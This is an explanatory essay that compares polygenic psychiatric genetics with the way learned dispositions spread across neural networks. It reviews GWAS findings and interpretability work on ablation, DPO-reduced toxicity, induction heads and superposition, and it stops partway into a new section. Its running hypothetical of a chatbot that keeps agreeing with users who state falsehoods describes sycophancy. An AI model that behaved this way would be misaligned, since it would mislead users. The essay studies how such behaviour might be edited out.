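# Many small causes in genes and in neural networks: why editing one component may not remove a learned disposition

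## Many small genetic causes, and what would count as their equivalent in a network

A polygenic trait is one that many genetic variants influence, most of them only slightly. A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. Height is polygenic, and so is the risk of schizophrenia, depression and the other common psychiatric disorders. Estimates of the number of variants involved in these disorders range from several thousand to more than ten thousand. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them all together. A trained network can have a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts. The disposition may come from a few of those numbers or, like a polygenic trait, from a great many.

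Suppose an engineer wants a chatbot to stop agreeing with users who state something false. She finds one component of the network, a part she can edit on its own, whose activity rises whenever the chatbot agrees with a mistaken user. She deletes it, but the chatbot goes on agreeing with mistaken users about as often as before. The component may have accompanied the behaviour without causing it. It may have been a real cause, but one among a thousand, with an effect too small to notice. Or other components may have compensated for its loss. The engineer can't tell from this result alone which explanation is right, and each calls for a different next step.

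Psychiatric geneticists spent about two decades on a similar problem. They first looked for single genes and mostly failed, but they eventually found thousands of variants and developed good methods for measuring small causes. It is not yet known whether neural networks resemble genomes in this respect. Some experiments suggest many small contributions, some a handful of decisive parts, and some a few shared channels, and the comparison may be misleading. Most people who run experiments on networks do not use genetic terms, so the comparison is generally not theirs.

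### The search for single genes

Early research on the genetics of depression concentrated on candidate genes. Researchers would pick a gene on biological grounds, for example because an antidepressant acts on the protein it encodes, and compare how often one version of the gene appeared in patients and in healthy people. It was reasonable at the time to hope for a single gene of very large effect, because such genes exist for other diseases. The geneticist Naomi Wray, in *Hypotheses of How Common Variants Create Risk for Psychiatric Disorders*, names HTT in Huntington's disease and BRCA1 in breast cancer among the examples.

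For depression, the best-known candidate was SLC6A4, a gene involved in transporting serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. According to a CU Boulder news release, *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019), research going back twenty years had suggested that people with a "short" version of the gene had a much higher risk of depression, especially after early-life trauma. In 2013, the review *The Genetics of Major Depression* reported more than 1,500 publications on almost 200 genes, with little agreement between research groups. Researchers had pooled the available studies for 26 of those genes, and seven passed the significance test of p < 0.05, where chance alone would give one or two. One pooled analysis of 39 studies of SLC6A4 gave an odds ratio of 1.09, where 1 would mean that the odds of having the disorder are the same with and without the variant. Other pooled analyses of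 the same gene found no significant effect.

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the candidate gene approach on the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. They preregistered their analyses, fixing them in public before looking at the results, and ran them on samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They tried several definitions of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and recurrence. They looked for effects of the variants alone and for effects found only in combination with childhood abuse or poverty, because defenders of the candidate genes had often appealed to such combinations. They found no clear association of either kind. As a set, the 18 genes predicted depression no better than other genes did.

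Border and colleagues examined whether large surveys had missed real effects by measuring depression badly, and found that measurement error was unlikely to explain the null result. They concluded that most of the reported associations were probably false positives. A genomics panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health, quoted in the review *Major Depressive Disorder*, recommended that researchers abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric traits in favour of large studies that do not choose a gene in advance. These findings do not make depression any less heritable. Matthew Keller, the senior author of the 2019 study, told CU Boulder that a great many variants influence depression, each with a minuscule effect.

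### How a genome-wide study works

Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) replaced candidate-gene studies. Researchers collect DNA from thousands of people with a disorder (cases) and without it (controls). They read several hundred thousand variants directly with a chip and infer millions more, using the fact that neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. At each variant, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version, or allele. The researchers test each variant separately to see whether the number of copies predicts being a case. They correct for ancestry, since an allele that is more common in one population would otherwise look like a cause. Millions of tests produce many false positives at p < 0.05, so the standard threshold is p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, the rough number of independent common variants.

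The standard reference for schizophrenia is Trubetskoy and colleagues (2022), *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia*. They tested 7,585,078 variants in 74,776 cases and 101,023 controls. For the strongest signals, they added data from the Icelandic company deCODE genetics, which brought the totals to 76,755 cases and 243,649 controls. They found 287 loci, which are stretches of DNA where at least one variant passed the significance threshold.

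Finding a locus does not by itself identify the causal variant, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together and a harmless one can show the same association as the causal one. Yao, Harder and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting genomic results for psychiatric disorders to human brain cell types*, note that the median locus among the 287 overlaps two protein-coding genes and that 13% of the loci contain none. Trubetskoy and colleagues tried to narrow the regions down by fine-mapping, a statistical method that assigns each variant a probability of being the causal one. Five or fewer variants accounted for 95% of that probability in only 33 of 255 regions, and a single variant did in nine. They proposed 120 genes as likely to explain some of the associations. The engineer with her suspicious component has a milder form of this difficulty, because she can delete the component and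 observe the result, which nobody can do with a patient's genome.

Each locus has a small effect. *Whole-exome sequencing analysis identifies risk genes for schizophrenia* (Chick, Holmans and colleagues, 2025) reports an average odds ratio of 1.06 across the 287 loci, ranging from 1.04 to 1.23. About one person in a hundred develops schizophrenia, so an odds ratio of 1.06 raises a person's risk from 1% to roughly 1.06%, and almost everyone who carries such an allele never develops the disorder.

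Effects this small explain why the candidate-gene studies failed. In a study with N cases and N controls, for an allele with frequency p, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is about 1/√(N·p(1−p)). With N = 1,000 and p = 0.3, the standard error is 0.069, which is larger than the true effect of 0.058 (the logarithm of 1.06). An estimate has to reach 0.135, an odds ratio of 1.14, to be significant at p < 0.05. In a study of this size, the variant can therefore reach significance only if chance more than doubles its apparent effect. Border and colleagues had noted this pattern of large effects in samples far smaller than theirs. Giving the same variant an even chance of passing the genome-wide threshold takes around 42,000 cases and as many controls. An engineer who tests a favourite component on a few dozen prompts runs a similar risk, though she can add prompts far more easily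 than a geneticist can add patients.

### What the parts add up to

Each variant contributes little, but their combined effect is considerable. Twin and family studies put the heritability of schizophrenia, the share of the variation between people that is associated with genetic differences, at 60–80%. Trubetskoy and colleagues estimated that the common variants they measured together account for 24% of the variation in liability, a person's underlying degree of risk. They estimated this from the overall pattern of associations across the genome, without needing to know which variants were responsible.

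Predicting a particular person's risk is harder because it requires knowing the variants. Geneticists use a polygenic score, which multiplies the number of copies of each risk allele by its estimated effect and adds up the products. In the median cohort, a score built from all variants with p < 0.05 explained 7.3% of the variation in liability, while a score restricted to variants that passed the strict threshold explained 2.4%. The variants that geneticists could identify with confidence therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation that common variants explain in total. The rest can be measured as a sum, but most of the variants responsible for it have not been identified. Similarly, researchers might have good evidence that a disposition in a network depends on very many components and still be able to identify only a few.

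The small effects in the score can add up to a large difference in risk. Trubetskoy and colleagues compared the 1% of people with the highest scores to the 1% with the lowest, and found an odds ratio of 39 for schizophrenia. A high score is still not a diagnosis. Frach, David and colleagues (2026), in *Polygenic scores in psychiatric research and clinical practice*, put the lifetime risk of people in the top 1% of scores at 4–6%, so about 95 in 100 of them never develop schizophrenia.

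*Charting the Landscape of Genetic Overlap Between Mental Disorders and Related Traits* uses a model called MiXeR to estimate how many variants affect a trait. The model assumes that a variant either has no effect on the trait or has an effect drawn from a bell curve. Fitting the model means finding the fraction of variants with effects and the width of the curve that best reproduce the GWAS results. The researchers then counted how many variants, starting with the strongest, are needed in the model to explain 90% of the heritability due to common variants. They stopped at 90% to avoid counting variants with almost no effect.

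| Trait | Estimated number of causal variants |
|---|---|
| Height | 4,000 |
| ADHD | 5,600 |
| Bipolar disorder | 8,600 |
| Schizophrenia | 9,600 |
| Years of education | 13,200 |
| Depression | 14,500 |

These counts are model estimates that depend on a cut-off chosen for convenience, and the ADHD figure rests on only 19,099 cases and 12 loci that had passed the threshold. Their order of magnitude is still informative. If the 9,600 variants for schizophrenia shared nine tenths of the 24% about equally, each would account for about 0.002% of the variation in liability. Wray also warns that if one diagnosis covers two biologically distinct diseases, each with its own variants, a GWAS of the combined diagnosis will make the trait look more polygenic than either disease is. She thinks the extreme version of this is unlikely, because it would produce an unusual distribution of effects that nobody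 has seen. The same concern applies to networks, where "agreeing with a mistaken user" could easily be a label for several behaviours with separate causes.

In January 2026 Bigdeli and colleagues, in *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations*, added more than 100 regions to the list of loci associated with schizophrenia and identified associations in people of African ancestry, whom earlier studies had largely left out. The current depression GWAS in people of European ancestry has 412,305 cases and 1,588,397 controls, according to *Identifying circulating protein targets for common factors underlying schizophrenia*. Studies this large would be unlikely to miss a common variant with an effect far larger than the others. Yao and colleagues likewise point out that several kinds of genetic study of schizophrenia had ample power to find a few causal genes shared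 by most patients, and found none.

### One variant, several disorders

Most of the variants that affect one psychiatric disorder also affect others, a phenomenon called pleiotropy. In the MiXeR estimates, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share about 8,500 variants, with about 100 specific to bipolar disorder and 1,100 to schizophrenia. Schizophrenia and ADHD share about 5,400, nearly all of the variants that affect ADHD. Their overall genetic correlation is nonetheless weak (0.19) because only 58% of the shared variants push both disorders in the same direction, so much of their effects cancel out in the average.

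The broadest survey so far is the work of the Cross-Disorder group of the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international collaboration. In *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025), published in *Nature*, the group combined GWAS results covering 1,056,201 cases. It then looked for a small number of factors, statistical dimensions of shared risk, that would reproduce the correlations among the fourteen disorders. Five did so well:

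- compulsive disorders, mainly anorexia nervosa and obsessive–compulsive disorder
- schizophrenia and bipolar disorder
- neurodevelopmental disorders, mainly autism and ADHD
- internalizing disorders, namely depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder
- substance-use disorders

On average, the five factors accounted for about 66% of a disorder's genetic variance, but for Tourette's syndrome 87% of it lay outside them. The group linked 238 loci to the factors. Some loci did not fit the factors well. For example, the genes for breaking down alcohol matter for alcohol-use disorder but have little to do with dependence on other drugs. The main analysis included only people of European-like ancestry because the other samples were too small.

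So thousands of small causes are compatible with a good deal of order at a higher level, though it is less clear what kind of order. A factor of this sort summarises correlations, and a correlation between two disorders could come from a common biological process or from many separate genes that happen to affect both. The same doubt applies to neural networks, where researchers often find that one quantity tracks a disposition very well.

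### The exceptions: rare variants of large effect

A GWAS covers common variants, here those whose less frequent version makes up at least 1% of copies in the population. To study rare variants, researchers instead sequence the protein-coding parts of the genome (the exome) and count damaging mutations in each gene. The SCHEMA consortium did this for schizophrenia with 24,248 cases and 97,322 controls. *Rare coding variants in ten genes confer substantial risk for schizophrenia* (Singh et al., 2022) reported ten genes in which very rare mutations multiply the odds of the disorder by 3 to 50.

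The largest study of this kind, *Analysis of Rare Coding Variation Identifies New Genetic Contributors to Schizophrenia* (Sealock, Dowd and colleagues, September 2026), compared 87,959 cases with 150,587 controls. It found 16 genes at the strict threshold and 24 more at a looser one. Half of these 40 genes are also linked to developmental delay, autism or bipolar disorder, so rare variants can be pleiotropic too. The lists are still changing. GRIN2A, which encodes part of a receptor for the messenger glutamate, was one of the ten genes found in 2022 but is not among the 16 from 2026. ZNF136, which Chick and colleagues had promoted to the strict threshold in 2025, is also absent from the 16.

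Some genetic causes are also copy number variants, in which a stretch of DNA is missing or duplicated. Another study of September 2026, *Contribution of copy number variants to schizophrenia in East Asian populations*, brought the number of loci where these variants are linked to schizophrenia to 15. The most studied is the 22q11.2 deletion on chromosome 22. Musliner, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *The potential for genomics to help guide preventive strategies in psychiatry*, note that this deletion accounts for only 0.5–1% of cases and that 75% of carriers never develop schizophrenia.

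Variants with large effects do exist, but they explain little of the disorder in the population because so few people carry them. Chick and colleagues estimate that rare variants account for around 5% of the variation in liability. These variants also do not act alone. Frach and colleagues describe a study of people with the 22q11.2 deletion in which 33% of those with a high polygenic score developed schizophrenia, against 9% of those with a low one. Even for Huntington's disease, the textbook single-gene disorder, Wray cites a study that found 21 other variants associated with the age at which it begins. A network could easily have the same mix of a few strong components and many weak ones, so finding a strong component does not show that the weak ones are unimportant.

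### The liability-threshold model

Geneticists tie these findings together with a model that is more than half a century old. It supposes that every person has a liability to the disorder, a quantity nobody observes directly:

L = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ + e, and the disorder follows when L > T

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of risk allele i the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and βᵢ is the effect of one copy. T is the threshold, and e stands for everything else, including upbringing, illness and chance. L follows a bell curve in the population. If we measure L in standard deviations from the average, a disorder that affects 1% of people has its threshold at 2.33.

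On this scale a common allele with an odds ratio of 1.06 raises liability by about 0.022. The increase is the same for everyone who carries the allele, but its effect on their risk depends on the liability they already have. In the general population the allele adds 0.06 of a percentage point to a risk of 1%. In a group whose average liability is one standard deviation higher, with the same spread, the risk is about 9% and the allele adds nearly 0.4 of a point, six times as much. Wray describes the effects as additive on the scale of liability but far from additive on the scale of disease. She notes that decades of data have given no reason to reject the model as a working tool. It is still a convenient idealisation, and she mentions that other models imply a curve of the same shape.

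The model also puts rare and common variants on one scale by adding their effects in the same sum. If carriers of the 22q11.2 deletion have a risk of 20–25%, the deletion must raise liability by around 1.5 or 1.6 standard deviations, as much as about 70 of the common alleles combined. The model also explains why two patients with the same diagnosis may share hardly any risk alleles. Wray expects each patient's collection to be unique or nearly so, since many different combinations of alleles exceed the threshold.

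One consequence bears directly on the engineer. Take a person whose liability lies well past the threshold and imagine removing a single common risk allele. The liability drops by 0.022 and the person still has the disorder. The allele was a genuine cause, and taking it away changed nothing that a doctor could see. (How many such removals it would take is a separate calculation.)

### The parts of a language model

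Before asking whether anything similar happens in a network, we need to know what there is to remove. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The sizes below are for GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose insides researchers still like to study because it is small. Current models have the same general design but are thousands of times larger.

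For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token and 12 layers. Each layer takes the current list as input, computes an update and adds it to the list, so the final list is the sum of the initial list and every layer's update. Researchers call this list the residual stream. They say a layer "reads from" the stream when it takes the list as input and "writes to" it when it adds an update.

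Attention heads and neurons compute the updates. An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens, such as the name of a city mentioned two sentences ago. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. A neuron computes a single number from the current list and adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number. There are 3,072 neurons in each layer, 36,864 in all. How heads and neurons behave depends on the model's weights, roughly 124 million numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the temporary values the model computes while processing a particular prompt.

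At the end the model converts the final list into a score for every token it might produce next, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation, and suppose the choice comes down to "Yes" or "No". The margin is the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". More generally, it is the difference in score between the behaviour in question and its alternative. Since the final list is a sum, and the scores depend on it in a nearly linear way, the margin breaks up into contributions:

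M = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + c₀, and "Yes" is the likelier answer when M > 0

Each c is the contribution of one head or neuron, and c₀ collects what remains. The formula clearly resembles the liability formula, which is why the comparison is worth trying. Suppose the margin is 2.0 and the engineer's component contributes 0.1. With the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities, the model answers "Yes" 88% of the time. Deleting the component lowers the margin to 1.9 and the rate to 87%, a change she would need thousands of trials to notice.

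The contributions add up for a given prompt when every component is in place. Deleting one component changes the input to all later layers, so their contributions may also change, and the margin may fall by more or less than 0.1. In the liability model, by contrast, removing one allele does not change the effects of the others.

Researchers can intervene in several ways. Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average over many prompts, to see what changes. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and it typically shifts a very large number of weights by a small amount each. Other methods act on a direction instead of a component. A direction is a fixed pattern across a layer's activations that can be treated as a single quantity, and it is written as a list of 768 numbers, d, scaled to length one. To find a candidate, researchers often average the activations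 over prompts where the behaviour occurs and subtract the average over prompts where it does not. The amount of the direction in an activation list x is the product x·d, obtained by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Steering replaces x with x + αd while the model runs, where α is a positive or negative number that the researcher chooses. Projection ablation replaces x with x − (x·d)d, so that none of the direction remains. Both leave the weights unchanged and have an effect only while the researcher applies them.

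### Candidate equivalents

Each match between a genetic term and a network term needs an argument, and some matches are weaker than others. A variant is a difference between people, whereas a weight is a number that every copy of a model has, so the closest equivalent of a variant may be the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight. Genes and attention heads are both ready-made units, but they may not be the right units for explaining a disposition. The match between pathways and directions depends on whether many weights act through a few shared quantities, much as most variants in the omnigenic model act through a smaller set of core genes.

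The table below is a proposal to be tested. Its last column gives, for each pair, a result that would count against it.

| In genetics | Proposed equivalent in a network | What the two would have in common | What would count against the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | Weight, or the change in a weight during fine-tuning | A very numerous unit with a small effect on the outcome | Changing single weights often adds or removes a disposition |
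| Gene | Neuron or attention head | A ready-made unit whose working depends on many smaller ones | Neurons and heads have no stable role from one prompt to the next |
| Pathway | Direction | A channel through which many small effects reach the outcome | Removing the direction leaves the disposition in place |
| Liability | Margin | A sum that decides the outcome once it passes a threshold | Ablating two components together changes the margin far more, or far less, than the two separate ablations would suggest |
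| Disorder | Disposition | A label for a pattern of behaviour that may have different causes in different cases | The behaviour varies so much with wording that no stable tendency exists |

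## The view that a learned disposition is spread over many small contributions

If genomes are a good guide to networks, the component the engineer deleted may well have contributed to the chatbot's agreement with mistaken users, but with an effect too small for her to see. Thousands or millions of weights would each push the margin up or down a little, and the disposition would be their sum. The many components with small effects would together contribute more than the few with the largest effects. The case for this view rests partly on how training works and partly on experiments that compared a few leading components with a much larger group.

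### Why training would spread a behaviour

Training repeatedly measures the network's error on a batch of examples and then changes the weights a little to reduce it. The usual method, gradient descent, works out for each weight how fast the error would change if that weight alone moved. If gᵢ is this slope for weight i, and η is a small number that sets the size of the steps, then a step of training has this effect:

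Δwᵢ = −η gᵢ, and the error falls by about η(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

Suppose a million weights have the same slope, so that each could make the chatbot slightly more agreeable. One training step moves them all by the same tiny amount. A single weight would have to move a million times as far to produce the same fall in error, and the formula, which holds only for small changes, would probably fail long before that.

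The error also depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks that give identical answers have the same error, even if one produces them with fifty weights and the other with fifty million. Ordinary training therefore does not reward a network for keeping a behaviour in one place.

This argument gives a reason to expect some spreading, but it does not establish how much. Slopes can differ greatly between weights, and when a few weights have very steep slopes, most of the change will happen in them.

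### More features than neurons

Another reason is limited space. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, that is, more than there are numbers in a layer's list of activations. A list of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the length of the list. Features stored this way interfere with one another, so when one is present, the readings of others change slightly.

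Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

It matters that features are often absent, because the network can misread features that are present together. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with the value 1 adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. The network can filter this out by ignoring small readings. But if two features with a common neighbour are present together, the absent neighbour gets a reading of 0.62, while the two present features get only 0.19 each. Such errors do little harm if they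 are rare, and many features of language are rare. For example, most sentences do not mention a dog.

The general idea is much older. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described distributed representations, in which many units together represent one thing and each unit helps represent many things. Superposition would have the same result. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a feature that has no neuron to itself lies along a direction that spans many neurons. Each of those neurons then responds to several features, so researchers call it polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and pieces of computer code.

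Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, but they are not proof of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that neurons can be polysemantic even when the features' directions are all at right angles to one another, because those directions need not line up with the neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that a network's random initial weights can also cause polysemanticity, by leading two features to settle on the same neuron even when there are more neurons than features.

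### The likeness to pleiotropy

A polysemantic neuron is the closest counterpart in a network to a pleiotropic variant. Removing a variant that affects both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder would alter the risk of both. Similarly, if the engineer deletes a neuron that responds both to mistaken users and to date formats, the chatbot may become slightly less agreeable and slightly worse with dates.

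If she needs to delete a thousand such neurons, these side effects add up, and she can't easily predict them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) attributes part of this difficulty to interference, in which overlapping features can affect one another in complicated ways. Some side effects could be improvements, just as a variant that raises the risk of schizophrenia may lower the risk of ADHD.

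The likeness between genes and neural networks has limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes layers that contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single feature, and suggests that the most important or most frequent features may have dedicated neurons. In the toy network, too, the most important features were the first to be represented. A chatbot can agree or disagree with its user in almost every conversation, so agreement might be one of these features. If so, the engineer would find the disposition easier to remove than this view predicts.

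### How preference training reduces toxicity

The most detailed evidence for the view comes from *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of further training that developers often use to adjust a language model to people's preferences. Given pairs of continuations of the same text, DPO makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. According to an earlier explanation, DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by turning down a few "toxic neurons", which add patterns associated with insults and obscenities to the residual stream. The study tested this explanation on four models.

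They trained each model on 24,576 pairs and had it continue 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. To find the toxic neurons, they found a direction in the activations that separates toxic comments from harmless ones and picked the 256 neurons whose output patterns were most similar to it. Then, in the original model, they set only those 256 neurons to their average activations after DPO, a method called activation patching. If the earlier explanation were right, these few changes would produce most of the drop in toxicity that DPO caused.

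| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from the 256 most toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that shifted against toxicity (number of neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% (57,501) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% (239,460) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% (123,898) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% (238,236) |

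The 256 neurons accounted for less than a quarter of the drop in toxicity in every model, and for about 3% in two of them. Most of the drop came from small shifts throughout the network. In Llama, the typical neuron's activation changed by less than 1%. Between 52% and 58% of neurons shifted in a way that lowered toxicity, and the shifts in the rest raised it. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons whose shifts lowered it, they reproduced roughly the whole effect of DPO. In two models the patch had a larger effect than DPO, probably because it left out the neurons whose shifts raised toxicity.

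On average, each of the 256 toxic neurons in Llama had about 35 times the effect of a neuron in the larger group, but there were so few of them that their combined effect was small. Similarly, the schizophrenia variants that pass the strict threshold have larger effects than most, but together they explain only about a tenth of what all common variants explain.

Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without any training. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity direction and changed each activation by 1%, reducing the activity of neurons that promote toxicity and increasing that of neurons that oppose it. Toxicity fell at least as much as it had with DPO in all four models. The edited models also predicted Wikipedia text better than the DPO-trained ones in all four cases, but they did worse on another measure of language quality, overlap with real Wikipedia sentences.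 In Llama, the overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.196 after the edit, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

These counts of shifted neurons are the best numbers available for the view, but some of the shifts may have a common cause. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer and could shift thousands of neurons at once. Yang and colleagues also measured every shift along a single toxicity direction, so the many neurons may all act through that direction. They studied what DPO changed, which may differ from what made the model toxic. They suspect that the shifts are so widespread because DPO includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original.

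### Copying repeated text

Ablation is a more direct test because it shows what the model loses when components stop working. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage. Attention heads called induction heads look back to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Induction is an ability rather than a disposition in the sense used here, but it is easy to measure precisely.

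Each test prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Nothing the model learned in training helps it predict random tokens, so it can predict the copy well only by using the first block. The measure of induction is how much better the model predicts the copy than the first block. Wang ablated heads by fixing each head's output at its average, and recorded what share of this advantage disappeared.

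Wang chose the heads in two ways. One set contained the five induction heads that attended most strongly to the right earlier token. The other was a "community", which Wang found from the weights alone. For every pair of heads, Wang calculated how closely the directions the earlier head writes to match those the later head reads from. Wang then linked the pairs with unusually strong matches and divided the resulting network into groups. The community is the group that contains most of the five induction heads.

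GPT-2-large predicts the copy better than the first block. Ablating the five best-known induction heads removed 3.6% of this advantage. Ablating the community of 184 heads, out of the model's 720, removed 108.5%, so the model then predicted the copy worse than the first block. As controls, Wang ablated random sets of 184 heads. Sets that matched the community's number of heads in each layer removed 20.3% (the median of five), although they had to include ten of the community's own heads because some layers had too few others. Sets drawn entirely from outside the community removed 23.9%.

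The choice of heads clearly mattered, but removing a quarter of a model's heads also does a great deal of general damage. Without the community, the probability the model gave to the correct next token in ordinary text fell by a factor of about 120 on average, so it is hard to say how much of the lost copying was specific to induction.

The result is clearer in GPT-2-medium, where the five heads accounted for 4.7% of the advantage and a community of 47 heads for 93.4%. Random sets of the same size accounted for only 2.0%. The model's predictions of the first block barely changed, so general damage can't explain the result. In the other four models that Wang tested, however, the five heads alone accounted for between 41% and 64% of the advantage.

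Wang also ablated neurons in GPT-2 small, ranking them by how strongly they feed into the induction heads. Ablating the top 100 neurons removed 0.6% of the advantage, the top 300 removed 3.4% and the top 1,000 removed 19.5%. Ablating random sets of 1,000 neurons, matched by layer, removed 0.1%. This suggests that the top-ranked neurons do contribute to copying, but no small group of them is crucial.

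### Lesions that disturb language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a language model write like a person with aphasia. The researchers asked each of 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and scored the answers with a classifier trained on patients' transcripts. The search removed each head alone and ranked the heads by their effect on this score. It then removed heads together, adding more in ranked order until the classifier's probability of aphasia, or of a particular type of it, exceeded 50%, and restored any heads whose removal was not needed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, removing between 1 and 578 heads.

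The researchers gave the models 15 short comprehension and repetition questions to see whether the damage went beyond the story or the recipe. The intact models got a median of 8.5 right, and the lesioned models got a median of 4. In 41 of the 54 cases, the model got at least two fewer right after the lesion.

The researchers then reran the lesioned models, restoring the normal output of some heads while the model read the question but keeping those heads off while it wrote the answer. Restoring all the heads recovered at least half of the lost items in 39 of the 41 cases, while restoring only the best single head did so in 10. In the median case, a model answered 8 questions correctly with all heads restored and 5.5 with only the best one restored.

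"Best" here means the best of at most eight heads, which were tested because they mattered most for the story or the recipe. An untested head among the several hundred in a lesion might have done better. But picking the best head after seeing the scores biases the comparison in favor of single heads, and they still usually fell well short.

In the same study, for 4,484 of the 4,600 heads in these lesions, leaving that one head out of the lesion was enough to make the aphasia disappear, according to the classifier. This doesn't show that nearly every head is essential, because the search had already put back every head it could while keeping the score above the threshold, so most of the lesions it found were only just large enough. In the liability model, they resemble people just past the threshold, for whom removing almost any risk allele would bring them back below it.

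The lesions also affected abilities that have little to do with telling a story, as we would expect from the comparison with pleiotropy. In the two Llama-2 models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about world history fell from about 70% to between 20% and 27%, when guessing would give 25%. Lesions for different types of aphasia also overlapped. Broca's aphasia makes speech halting and ungrammatical, while Wernicke's aphasia leaves it fluent but nearly empty of meaning. In 13 pairs of lesions, each with one lesion for Broca's and one for Wernicke's in the same model and task, the paired lesions shared 517 heads in total, compared with 165 expected by chance. Some of this overlap comes from how the search broke ties, but without the tied heads they still shared 383, compared with 156 expected by chance.

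### Many small causes or many spares

When single heads have small effects and a group has a large one, there are at least two possible explanations. Imagine two networks, each with ten heads that matter for some behaviour. In the first, every head supplies a tenth of the behaviour, so removing one reduces it by 10% and removing five reduces it by half. In the second, the heads are redundant: any one of them can supply the whole behaviour, so it persists until all ten are removed. An engineer who removes one head and then all ten will see nearly the same thing in both networks. If she removes the heads one after another, the behaviour will weaken steadily in the first network but stay intact in the second until she removes the last head.

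Wang interprets the copying results as redundancy and connects them with self-repair, in which other components partly compensate for an ablation. The numbers support this interpretation. In GPT-2-medium, ablating the five heads destroyed 4.7% of the advantage and ablating the rest of the community destroyed 75.4%, about 80% in total, but ablating all of them at once destroyed 93.4%. In GPT-2 small, ablating ten times as many neurons had more than thirty times the effect. If the neurons contributed independently and Wang's ranking put the most important ones first, the effect could have grown at most tenfold.

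The toxicity results look more like simple addition. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that had shifted against toxicity into four groups and patched one group after another, and the score fell further each time. In Mistral it went from 0.507 to 0.502, 0.307, 0.238 and 0.138. The lesion study counts against pure redundancy. If each head could fully replace the others, restoring any one of them would have brought back nearly all the lost items. But the heads need not be adding up small contributions either, because they could form a chain in which each depends on what the others provide. Restoring one head would then achieve little.

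The answer may also differ from one part of a network to another. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded how active each attention head was while models answered a range of prompts. They used these records to estimate how much information two heads share and how much the pair carries only in combination. Heads in early and late layers mostly duplicated one another, while those in the middle layers mostly worked in combination. The models' scores on mathematics problems fell most when the researchers added noise to the heads that worked most in combination, and least when they added it to the heads that duplicated others most. A large group of heads taken from many layers probably contains both kinds, so we can't tell from the total effect of removing the group how much comes from many small contributions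 adding up and how much from losing the last head that carried some duplicated information.

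## The view that a few parts carry most of a behaviour

One faulty copy of the gene HTT is enough to cause Huntington's disease, whatever other variants a person carries. Some behaviours of language models may likewise depend mostly on a few neurons, or even a single weight. If so, the engineer who deleted a component without effect may have picked the wrong one, and a better search would find the right few.

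The best evidence for this view comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues' *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026). They searched the model Llama-3.1-8B and found thousands of small groups of neurons that each do the same job across many prompts.

### From ten million prompts to groups of neurons

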